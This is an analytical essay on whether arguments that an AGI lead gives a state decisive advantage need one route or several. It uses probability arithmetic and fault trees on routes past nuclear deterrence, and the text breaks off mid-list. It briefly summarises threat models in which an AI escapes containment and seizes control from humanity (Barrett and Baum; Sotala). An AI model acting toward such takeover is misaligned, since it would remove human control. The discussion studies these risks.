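# Whether arguments for decisive advantage from AGI need one route to succeed or several

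## The race argument, nuclear retaliation, and how "or" and "and" change a probability

The race argument is that a state should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals do, because the first state to have it would gain a decisive advantage. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and a decisive advantage is one large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Most versions of the argument move quickly from AGI to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in all strategically important fields, and base their military claims on superintelligence. Writers on both sides list routes by which a lead in AI might produce such an advantage, such as finding a rival's submarines or launching cyberattacks.

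The chance that a list of routes leads to decisive advantage depends on whether the winner needs only one of them or all of them. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20% chance of working, and that they succeed or fail independently. (The 20%, like the other worked numbers below, is invented for illustration and is not a forecast.) If any one route is enough, the chance of decisive advantage is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the winner needs all five, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, which is lower by a factor of about 2,100.

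### Four claims inside the race argument

The argument rose to prominence in 2024, largely through two essays: *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Late that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, separates four theses that such documents tend to run together:

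- It is possible to develop an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. This leaves open how hard the technology would be to build, and when anyone could build it.
- Other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first country with that advantage.
- The United States can get such an AI in the present technological, social and geopolitical situation, and soon enough to justify the investment.
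- Trying to get it is the best bet for making American values dominate the future, even if the attempt provokes a hostile reaction from rivals or allies.

The case for racing is conjunctive, meaning that it succeeds only if all four of its conditions hold. A disjunctive argument needs only one of its routes to succeed. Mateusz observes that people usually argue about whether racing is the best bet and treat the other three conditions as background.

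The safe way to combine the four theses is to estimate how likely each one is given that the earlier ones are true, and then multiply those estimates. Multiplying a separate estimate for each thesis would count some doubts twice. For example, the United States cannot get a technology in time unless the technology is possible. Suppose someone gives 60% to "possible" and 30% to "possible, and the US gets it in time". The chance that both hold is 30%, but multiplying the two figures would give 18%. The correct calculation multiplies the 60% chance that the technology is possible by the 50% chance that the US gets it in time if it is possible, which gives 30%.

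Whether AI could give a decisive advantage is still a different question from when it would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. An AI several rungs up might well give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival with only today's AI, but that doesn't mean it would give one over a rival a single rung behind, and races tend to produce close rivals. The paper adds that a state expecting to fall behind may turn to sabotage, or even targeted missile strikes, before the leader gets far enough ahead.

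Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn the same worry into a condition on speed. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the gain were gradual, other states could keep rough parity through their own projects, or see what was coming and interfere. Aschenbrenner accepts this condition and thinks it may hold. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that if AI systems speed up AI research itself and set off a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of mere months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

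Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast AI improves and how far apart the competing projects are. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale extrapolates from today's large language models and expects the move from human level to strong superintelligence to take months to years at best, rather than the hours to weeks that earlier theorists imagined. Several projects could then be making that move at once, with none far ahead. Aschenbrenner's argument is still compatible with this, since it needs a lead of only months, but it depends on the leader keeping that lead throughout, despite theft, imitation and attack.

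The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an older estimate of the gap in a guest passage for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely. The gap is smaller for a superpower than for a small team, since a superpower starts with a large share of the world's output and already has an army.

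Game theory can address whether racing is still the best bet once rivals react. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state choosing between racing and safety. The better choice depends on the capability gap between the rivals and on the risk of catastrophe from a superintelligence that nobody controls. Above a certain threshold of risk, pausing is the rational response. This result follows partly because the model allows states to count ruin as worse than losing to a rival, which seems reasonable. Katzke and Futerman likewise describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that both held back and races only if it believes the other will, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race whatever it believed.

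Advocates of racing commonly reply that China will race regardless. Mateusz found little sign of that as of early 2025, and thought the Chinese leadership was mostly interested in specific applications of AI. That assessment is now well over a year old, and intentions can change faster than arsenals. If China will race regardless, a trust dilemma gives the United States a reason to race too, but otherwise an American project meant to win the race might cause China to start racing.

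### How much advantage is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In Katja Grace's summary of the book, "it" refers to an AI project, and the question is whether a single project will get to dictate the future. Writers on the race apply the idea to a state instead, and they tend to use looser terms. Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage".

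Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. They are close in purpose, but a state can have robust military superiority over a rival that could still destroy its capital. Bostrom's term rules that out, at least if the rival would use its weapons. Establishing superiority is therefore not enough to support conclusions about domination.

An actor could also gain a decisive advantage without using it. Bostrom asks separately whether a project will gain the advantage and whether it will then use it to form a singleton, a single global decision-making agency able to solve all major coordination problems. pimpale combines the two questions by defining an actor as having a decisive advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

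The choice of definition affects which routes belong on a list. pimpale gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might regard it as a way to win, but no democracy could, so it is not a route for a democracy. Mateusz makes a similar allowance by asking whether a state could impose its values without unacceptable moral harm. Under Bostrom's definition, doubts about whether a state would be willing to use a route come in later, as another condition the race argument has to meet. Under either definition, an analyst has to count these doubts exactly once.

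### Why nuclear weapons are the test

A superintelligent lead might give a state a richer economy and a better army than anyone has ever had, but it could still not be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman therefore list a further condition besides speed, that superintelligence must be able to undermine a nuclear power's credible threat to retaliate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

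Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by making it look too harmful to them, or too uncertain to be worth it. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology and national security director at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike. This is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The number of warheads a state owns matters less than how many would survive, because striking first is suicidal if enough remain to do unacceptable damage.

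States make their weapons survivable by keeping them in different places and protecting them in different ways. The United States has three kinds of launcher:

- land-based missiles, which sit in hardened silos;
- submarines, which carry ballistic missiles and are extremely hard to find underwater;
- bombers, which carry weapons by air.

Russia and China also put land-based missiles on large trucks that move around and hide. The United States considered such trucks politically unviable because people would not accept nuclear missiles being driven through their cities. Britain relies on submarines alone. In most of these countries, an attacker who destroys one kind of launcher still faces the others.

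Nuclear forces need an order to fire before they can retaliate. Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications and procedures by which leaders detect an attack and give that order. It has to work during and after an attack, when it would be under the greatest strain. A rival who could reliably stop the order from reaching the forces would prevent a second strike even if every missile survived.

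In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that stability depends on this kind of survivability, and that they would give priority to "highly survivable systems" to remove incentives for a first strike. As Katzke and Futerman point out, a technology that made those systems vulnerable would take away the stability the two governments were trying to protect and give a rival reason to act before the technology arrived.

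Winter-Levy uses Russia to show how the ability to launch a second strike protects a weaker country. He tells 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior. The United States still cannot dictate to Russia on matters that Russia's leaders care about enough, because they can always take steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. Following the deterrence theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, he says that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning who is more willing to run the risk and who cares more about the outcome. Deterrence limits what one nuclear state can demand of another, especially where territory or the survival of a regime is at stake, but it doesn't end coercion or rule out war.

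Even a small amount of retaliation can sustain this limit. Katzke and Futerman suppose that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China, but say it would still be unwilling to lose a major American city in the process. If they are right, an AI that let the United States destroy nearly all of China's arsenal would provide only a partial advantage, because it would weaken China's deterrent without removing it.

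Much stronger powers often fail to achieve their aims even against opponents without nuclear weapons. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all against far weaker opponents, and judges that each failed in its aims. These wars show that winning battles and running a country afterwards are different tasks. They are weaker evidence about coercing a functioning government that fears destruction, which is the case most race arguments concern. The essay's other example, the Stone Age islanders of North Sentinel, who have driven off every attempt at contact, is weaker still because nobody has much to gain by subduing them, as Mateusz partly concedes.

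pimpale lists the assumptions behind mutual assured destruction, the condition in which either side can destroy the other after being attacked. Leaders must be able and willing to order a second strike, their forces must be able to launch it, and the strike must do damage that the attacker cares about. A decisive advantage has to break at least one of these assumptions. The ways to do so are joined by "or", which helps the race argument by raising the probability of success. But breaking even one assumption could take a great many separate successes joined by "and", which lowers that probability.

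### The arithmetic of alternatives and joint conditions

When any one route is enough, it is easiest to count failures. At least one route succeeds unless every route fails. If route 1 works with probability p₁, it fails with probability 1 − p₁, and so on for the others. When the routes are independent, so that learning how one turned out tells you nothing about the rest, the chances of failure multiply:

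P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When success takes every one of them, the chances of success multiply instead:

P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Real routes are rarely independent, and often nobody knows how they depend on one another. The individual probabilities still set limits. The chance of at least one success can't be lower than that of the likeliest route, and it can't be higher than the sum of all the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is larger. The chance that all succeed can't be higher than that of the least likely route. Its lower limit is the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that comes out negative. For routes with an illustrative 20% chance each:

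| Number of routes | Any one suffices, if independent | Any one suffices, limits | Success takes all, if independent | Success takes all, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 20–40% | 4% | 0–20% |
| 3 | 49% | 20–60% | 0.8% | 0–20% |
| 4 | 59% | 20–80% | 0.16% | 0–20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20–100% | 0.03% | 0–20% |

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures and each of the five routes works in 20 of them. If all five work in the same 20 futures, the chance that at least one works and the chance that all of them work are both 20%. If no two routes work in the same future, the five sets of 20 cover all 100 futures, so at least one route is certain to work and the chance that all of them work is zero. Any other overlap gives a chance between 20% and 100% that at least one route works, and between zero and 20% that all of them do.

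If the routes all succeed or fail together, the probability is the same whether the argument needs one route or all of them, and five routes give the same probability as one. The 67% at the start therefore depended on the assumption of independence as much as on the number of routes. Shared causes of failure can change the probability a great deal, though why routes to decisive advantage might have them is a separate question.

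Adding the probabilities is correct only at the opposite extreme, where the routes are mutually exclusive, which listed routes seldom are. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, an early list of this type, described four ways AIs, rather than states, could gain a decisive advantage over humans. He noted that these were not mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gathered power gradually might still find a way to leap ahead. Adding the probabilities of such scenarios double-counts the futures in which two of them happen.

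Structure also matters less to someone who is confident about every piece. Give each of the five a 90% chance, and with independence the answer is over 99.9% if one suffices and still 59% if success takes all five. An advocate who believes that superintelligence would almost certainly manage each task has little to fear from the word "and". It is the person at 20%, or 50%, whose conclusion depends on how the pieces fit together. (At 50% each, the two answers are 97% and 3%.)

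### A tree with both kinds of branching

Engineers draw such structures as fault trees, which they have long used to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The outcome is at the top, and the events that could produce it are below. Each junction is either an OR gate, which passes if any event beneath it happens, or an AND gate, which passes only if all of them do. Fault trees can also be used for outcomes that somebody wants.

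Here is a small tree for decisive advantage, with five pieces and the same illustrative 20% for each:

```
Retaliation removed                      OR: either route is enough
├── Route A: disarming strike            AND: all three
│   ├── land-based missiles destroyed    20%
│   ├── submarines destroyed             20%
│   └── bombers destroyed                20%
└── Route B: no order gets through       AND: both
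    ├── main communications disabled     20%
    └── every backup disabled            20%
```

A disarming strike is an attack meant to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Suppose the five conditions are independent and each has a 20% chance of holding. Route A needs three of them, so its chance of working is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Route B needs the other two, so its chance is 0.2², or 4%. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.992 × 0.96), or about 4.8%, compared with 67% when any one of the five conditions was enough and 0.03% when all five were required. If we don't know how the conditions depend on one another, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

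The argument is disjunctive at one level of the tree, because either of two routes would be enough, and conjunctive at the level below, because each route needs several things to go right together. Writers go wrong when they count these requirements as separate routes. "They could find the submarines, or destroy the missiles, or jam the communications" reads as a list of alternatives, but in this tree none of the three removes retaliation by itself.

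*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a tree that mixes "and" and "or" gates in a different order. Its top event is a catastrophe in which a superintelligence seizes control from humanity. Six conditions near the top must all hold. Superintelligence from self-improvement must be possible, and people must build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. Attempts to contain it must fail. Human attempts to make its goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting unsafely. Alternatives appear only below these conditions, because a project could build the seed AI in various ways.

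They assigned no probabilities to the tree because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. As an invented example, suppose each of the six conditions has a 90% chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all six hold is only 53%. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how they are related.

The race argument has a top layer like theirs, in that Mateusz's four theses all have to hold. The routes are beneath the claims that the technology is possible and that the United States can get it in time, because each route is a way for those claims to be true. The layer below the routes consists of the things each route has to accomplish.

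How much a doubt lowers the total therefore depends on where it falls in the tree. If it became certain that submarines will stay hidden whatever AI can do, route A would drop to zero, but the illustrative total would fall only from 4.8% to 4%, because route B does not involve finding submarines. Suppose instead that the 4.8% holds only if the United States has a superintelligence well before its rivals, and that the chance of this is one half. The total would then be 2.4%. Adding more routes would raise the 4.8%, but the total could not exceed 50%.

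## How writers list the routes to decisive advantage

Writers on decisive advantage usually list things a superintelligence could do to a rival's nuclear forces. They seldom say which items are alternatives and which must succeed together, so readers have to work out whether one would be enough before they can draw the argument as a tree.

Other people build on these lists. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its scenario of an American national AI project on the accounts by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. It names seven challenges the project would have to meet, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and converting the lead into a decisive advantage. The proposed routes are all ways of converting the lead, and how to do so is one of the questions Barnett and Scher leave open.

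### One campaign or several alternatives

The best-known list takes up a single paragraph of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. It opens with the claim that superintelligence would probably let its owner "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent", and then gives five items:

- Better sensors and analysis could locate even the quietest submarines, and mobile missile launchers too.
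- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear forces and strike at their command.
- Better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence.
- Robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, if there is an industrial explosion.
- Completely new science could do something else again, such as deactivating all the nuclear weapons remotely.

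The first item wouldn't disable any weapons by itself, because a navy that knows where every submarine is still has to sink them. The second is closest to a complete route, since the drones would both find the weapons and disable them. But "behind enemy lines" suggests work on land, and some submarines are likely to be at sea at any given time. The two missile-defence items would stop missiles that the rival has already launched, rather than take out its deterrent pre-emptively.

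Aschenbrenner introduces the mass-produced interceptors with "moreover". He may mean that better technology could stop a retaliatory strike and that, if it didn't, sheer numbers of interceptors could. Or he may mean that a working defence needs both, since thousands of interceptors are little use if they can't find their targets. He introduces the new science with "all of this is without even considering", which is ambiguous in the same way. "All of this" could refer to separate ways to win, with new science as one more, or to a single campaign in which sensors find the weapons, drones disable most of them and interceptors stop the rest.

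Suppose that finding the weapons, disabling them and intercepting missiles each have an invented 30% chance of success, and that the three are independent. If any one is enough, the campaign has a 66% chance of success. If it needs all three, the chance is 2.7%. If it can succeed either by interception alone or by both finding and disabling the weapons, the chance is 36%.

The surrounding text favours reading the list as a single campaign. Aschenbrenner says the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", which is more than most of the items could deliver alone. He also attributes them all to the same leap, in which superintelligence does decades of military research in a few years. The leader would then have the sensors, drones and interceptors together and no reason to rely on just one. On this reading, the five items illustrate one reason to expect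 success, the size of the technological lead, rather than five separate reasons.

His main historical evidence is the Gulf War. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, won the ground war in 100 hours, and lost 31 tanks while destroying over 3,000. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows what a technological lead can do to a conventional army. For missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, where Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. At that rate three missiles get through, which a country can absorb if they are conventional, but they could destroy three cities if they carry nuclear warheads.

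### A lead of months instead of years

Aschenbrenner separately claims that a rapid intelligence explosion could make a lead of mere months decisive, even before the winner has deployed its superintelligence widely. His examples are hacking that shuts down older militaries, smaller drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader and official, and advanced bioweapons. He introduces them with "e.g." and links them with "and", so his wording doesn't settle whether one would be enough. He calls this claim only plausible, whereas he calls the first one likely.

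The two claims describe different situations, so the short lead from one can't be combined with the missile shield from the other. A state would need time to build factories for thousands of interceptors per missile and to spread sensors through the oceans. Aschenbrenner associates "complete dominance" with a lead of a couple of years. A state with a lead of months would be limited to what it could do quickly.

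Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that a fast route might have the advantage of being harder to notice. Other states would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile shield, and would have time to respond. They might not notice that the country's AI had become far better at interpreting intelligence it was already collecting.

The shorter list also mixes different kinds of success. Hacking that shut down a whole military, including its nuclear forces, would remove the deterrent. Drones that threaten leaders work through fear but leave their missiles in place. Bioweapons would increase the harm the attacker could threaten, but nuclear-armed states already face threats of enormous harm and deter them by promising to retaliate. Aschenbrenner imagines weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. No democracy could plausibly use these, so they would also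 fail pimpale's test of political will.

### Amodei's lists

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), worries about an autocracy getting powerful AI first, and is not confident that democracies could then rely on nuclear weapons for protection. Powerful AI might find and strike submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches.

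The "or" makes these sound like alternatives, but most of them would need help:

- **Submarines.** Destroying them all would remove Britain's deterrent, but would leave the United States with its silos and bombers.
- **Operators.** An influence operation would have to reach enough people, in every branch of the nuclear forces, to prevent all launches.
- **Satellites.** Blinding them would take away early warning, but a country can still retaliate after an attack with whatever has survived it.

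The first of these also shows that the same item can be a complete route against one country but only part of one against another.

Amodei then writes that, "alternatively", an attacker might be able to take over countries with "only" AI surveillance and propaganda. The word "only" implies that this route would be sufficient by itself. The victim's weapons would all still work, but there would be no clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. In a footnote, he considers an attacker who attacks despite the nuclear threat, since it is unclear whether a democracy would use nuclear weapons to stop a drone swarm from conquering it.

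Amodei grants that perhaps none of the possibilities he lists is feasible, but says the stakes are too high to take the risk. That can be reasonable even if every route is unlikely. Aschenbrenner's prediction that the advantage would be decisive is a stronger claim, because it requires at least one complete route to be likely. Someone who quotes Amodei's possibilities in support of that prediction is treating routes that can't be ruled out as routes that would probably work.

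The same essay lists four tools for seizing power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. The adviser, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", would work out how best to use the other three and probably devise more. Because it would make the others more likely to succeed, it should not be counted as a fourth alternative.

Amodei says less about nuclear weapons in his other essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to each of military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. These groups divide the labour of one war effort. He likens a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The comparison fits conventional war, but the swordsmen had no means of retaliation comparable to a nuclear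 second strike.

*Machines of Loving Grace* doesn't list ways past a nuclear deterrent. Tegmark says in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call the strategy behind the essay the "entente", and he argues that it is against American security interests.

### What "independently sufficient" means

Of these writers, pimpale comes closest to saying whether the argument needs one route or several. He plans to examine eight pathways, which are a counterforce strike (an attack on a rival's military forces, including its nuclear weapons), drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, industrial capture, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns". He says he has listed only those that might be "independently sufficient" to mount an attack, and that a real attack would combine some of them.

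The two statements are compatible, since an attacker with two sufficient weapons might use both to be safe. But a pathway can be sufficient to mount an attack without being sufficient to win. "Independently" could also mislead someone who wants to calculate probabilities from the list. Two pathways can each be sufficient without the other and still not be statistically independent, for example if they always fail together.

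The eight routes also overlap. Drones, cyberweapons and nanotechnology are tools for carrying out a counterforce strike, which is its own entry on the list. If drones disabled a rival's missiles, that success would belong to two entries, and anyone who added their probabilities would count it twice.

Some of the listed routes succeed only if several conditions are all met. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale's post on the first pathway, defines success as incapacitating all other states' nuclear arsenals simultaneously, without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This one route therefore requires disabling the silos, mobile launchers and submarines of every other nuclear-armed country.

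According to pimpale, a decisive advantage must break at least one assumption behind mutual assured destruction. Whether breaking one is enough depends on how thoroughly the attacker breaks it. One of his examples is nuclear shelters, which could let a population survive a retaliatory strike. The strike would still leave cities in ruins, though, which most governments would find unacceptable. Another example, which requires no new technology, is a dictator who cares neither for his own life nor for his citizens and so has little to fear from retaliation against them.

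He also distinguishes public capabilities from covert ones. A state can get its way by revealing a public capability and threatening to use it. A covert capability works only while rivals don't know about it, so its owner gains nothing without using it. Some combinations are therefore awkward, because a government that reveals one superweapon to make a threat gives its rival a reason to search for the others.

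### Two ways of dividing the routes into three

Lalwani and Winter-Levy tell 80,000 Hours that a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying its whole arsenal, disabling its command and control networks, or building missile defences good enough that the threat of retaliation is no longer credible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, gives a different set of three routes: a disarming or decapitating first strike, defences against weapons of mass destruction, and "escalation management", which means getting the rival to choose not to retaliate.

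Together, these lists give an attacker four distinct ways to counter a rival's weapons: destroy them, stop the order to fire them, stop them from reaching their targets, or persuade the rival not to use them. The lists overlap, since the essay's first category contains the interview's first two and both lists include defences.

Both lists sort routes mainly by what they achieve, instead of mixing aims and tools as pimpale's list of eight does. A state that has destroyed every weapon doesn't also need to stop the order to fire. But the categories don't show how hard each result would be to achieve.

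Even these categories are not quite complete routes. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, designed to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone. An attacker could therefore disable a command network and still face retaliation. Missile defence is also incomplete, because a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile, so the essay requires defences to stop smuggled weapons and coastal torpedoes as well.

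In their detailed discussions, both sources describe some of the alternatives as parts of one operation. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack might only delay the rival's response, but that the delay could give the attacker time to track submarines and mobile launchers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the same point about a strike on command and control, which might suppress decisions for minutes or hours. It also says that defences need only deal with the missiles that survive a first strike.

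Escalation management is a different kind of route because the rival keeps its weapons throughout. The leading state would demand one concession at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. Meanwhile, it would use deniable attacks to weaken the rival's economy and AI to influence the rival's elite. In the essay's example, the United States builds up overwhelming conventional strength and uses propaganda to convince China's elite that a war over Taiwan would be unwinnable.

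The essay also gives the main objection to this route: nobody can reliably predict which demand will be one too many, since that may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour. The essay tentatively predicts that AI persuasion would work well on an unassisted leader, but not on one with trustworthy AI advisers of their own.

Its conclusions differ by country. The United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, since China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia might keep its weapons but fall so far behind economically that it becomes vulnerable to political collapse. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to overcome, because they have fewer warheads and many depend more on other countries.

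A decisive advantage has to work against every rival, so the chance of having one is no higher than the chance of overcoming the hardest rival. If, for illustration, the chance of success were 90% against the smaller powers, 50% against Russia and 20% against China, the chance of overcoming all of them would be at most 20%. Adding routes that work only against the weaker countries wouldn't raise that limit.

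### Unknown technology as a route

Several of these writers allow for weapons nobody has thought of yet. pimpale lists them as a separate entry, and Aschenbrenner says that new paradigms would matter more than the hacking and drones he can describe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy treats unforeseeable inventions as a separate type of answer to many questions about AI and deterrence, and concentrates on methods closer to what states already do.

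Adding an unknown route to a list of alternatives raises the total probability by the chance that the unknown route works and all the known ones fail. The illustrative tree of missiles, submarines, bombers and communications gave a total of 4.8%. If an unknown technology has a 20% chance of working when everything in that tree fails, the total rises to 24%. If that chance is 2%, the total rises to 6.7%. The difference between these two totals comes entirely from the assumption about the unknown technology.

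If the known routes came to 67%, the same two assumptions would give totals of 74% and 68%. An unknown route therefore matters most when the known routes are weak, and the total then depends mostly on the guess about the unknown route.

A route that relies on an unknown technology is hard to refute because it has no stated mechanism, so nobody can check its physics or design a countermeasure. Critics of submarine detection, by contrast, can point to the noise of the ocean, and critics of missile defence can point to decoys. An opponent could therefore refute every other route without refuting this one. The lack of a mechanism also makes the route hard to defend. Aschenbrenner's example, deactivating all nuclear weapons remotely, describes a result but no way of producing it.

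pimpale gives two reasons to expect that the decisive technology will be one we can already foresee. Early superintelligence would probably reach the easier technologies first, and these are likely to be ones people would otherwise have expected within 20 to 50 years. A state that wanted to win would also take the first workable option, because waiting would give rivals time to catch up. He adds that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some 30 years before they existed.

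One successful prediction is weak evidence of how many weapons came as a surprise. The bigger problem is that both of his reasons concern which technology a state would reach and use first. An unknown technology adds to the total only if the foreseeable ones have failed, and a state would then have strong reason to keep looking.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that intercontinental missiles, multiple warheads and thermonuclear weapons all strained deterrence. None of them overturned it, partly through luck and partly because each arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt. These cases give some support to the view that most new weapons do not defeat a second strike. But they are a poor guide to what would happen if a century of military progress took less than a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects.

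New inventions could also help the defender. Aschenbrenner expects both new weapons of mass destruction and new defences against them, and some of those weapons could give a threatened state another way to retaliate. The leader would probably get most inventions first, but a rival would need only one dependable means of retaliation.

There may also be limits that no invention can get around. Winter-Levy says that even powerful AI can't evade the laws of physics. He also reports an argument by RAND scholar Edward Geist that some of the problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is unsure whether he would go that far.

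### Routes to different results

The routes on these lists would lead to at least three results. Some would let the leading state remove a rival's nuclear deterrent, and some would let it defeat the rival's conventional forces. Others would leave the deterrent in place but give the leading state more leverage to extract concessions.

| Text | Routes | Stated or implied connection | What each would achieve by itself |
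|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, lead of years | Sensors; tiny drones; better missile defence; mass-produced interceptors; new science | Unstated; probably one campaign | Sensors: only information. Drones: removal of some or all of the deterrent. Defences: removal if almost nothing gets through. New science: removal, by assumption |
| *Situational Awareness*, lead of months | Hacking; drone threats to leaders; bioweapons | Unstated; examples linked by "and" | Hacking: defeat of conventional forces, and removal if it reaches the nuclear ones. The others: leverage |
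| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Striking submarines; influencing operators; attacking satellites | Alternatives ("or") | Usually part of removing the deterrent |
| The same essay | Surveillance with propaganda; calling the bluff with drones | Further alternatives | Surveillance with propaganda: political control, with the deterrent intact. Drones: defeat of conventional forces |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Strategy; drones; weapons research; intelligence | Parts of one effort | A contribution to defeating conventional forces |
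| pimpale | Eight pathways, from counterforce to unknown unknowns | Possibly sufficient alone; some combined in practice | Counterforce: removal. The others: depends on their use |
| 80,000 Hours | Destroying the arsenal; disabling command; missile defence | Alternatives, though cyberattack may support the first | Removal, if complete and without a backup |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | First strike; defences; escalation management | Alternatives that can also be combined | First strike and defences: removal, if complete. Escalation management: leverage |

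The formula for "at least one succeeds" gives a useful answer only if every route leads to the result in question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state has a 20% chance of removing a rival's deterrent, a 60% chance of being able to defeat its conventional forces and a 50% chance of gaining great leverage. If these outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one is 84%. But if a decisive advantage requires removing the deterrent, its probability is still 20%. The 84% is the chance that the state gains some advantage, which could be no more than a better bargaining position.

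Leverage can belong on the list if it eventually leads to the same result, but an advocate then has to include the chance that leverage makes a nuclear-armed rival submit. If that chance were one in ten, the route would contribute 5% instead of 50%, and the total would be 24%.

The evidence about that step mostly counts against the advocate. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet have little ability to make it give way on issues it cares about. He says sanctions, information operations and cyber operations have an extremely mixed record against nuclear-armed states. None of those attempts used superhuman persuasion, so we can't conclude from them that AI would fail too.

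On the other side, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Soviet Union, which collapsed with its arsenal intact after a long and expensive arms race with a richer rival. Economic pressure was one of several causes, and the collapse took decades. Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to limit what the United States can demand of it today.

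## What a disarming strike must achieve at the same time

Most of these lists include some form of disarming strike, which strategists have studied for decades. Such a strike would require many separate successes within the same few minutes or hours.

### The defender's "or" and the attacker's "and"

A nuclear-armed state can retaliate if any of its silos, submarines or mobile launchers survive. A disarming strike is therefore conjunctive, meaning that it succeeds only if it destroys all of these forces. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three forces has a 30% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 34% chance of destroying all three. A fourth force with the same chance of survival would cut the attacker's chance to 24%.

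The same logic can also help the attacker, because a surviving weapon can retaliate only if every step in a series succeeds, and the attacker can stop it by breaking any one of them. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that retaliation depended on planes, weapons, refuelling, bases, communications and attack routes all working together. He compared the stages to six jumps: "A system must get over all six." Long and Green quote him in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* as a reminder that analysts once thought a secure deterrent was hard to build.

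To prevent retaliation, the attacker has to stop at least one necessary step in every way the defender could retaliate. The defender has a great many ways to retaliate and needs only one to work.

### Six requirements

Govind Pimpale, who drew up the list of eight pathways as pimpale, has since set out what the counterforce strike would take. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, names six requirements that an attacker must meet simultaneously:

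- suppress launch on warning, which means firing back on the evidence of sensors before any warhead has landed;
- locate all the rival's nuclear submarines and destroy them within minutes;
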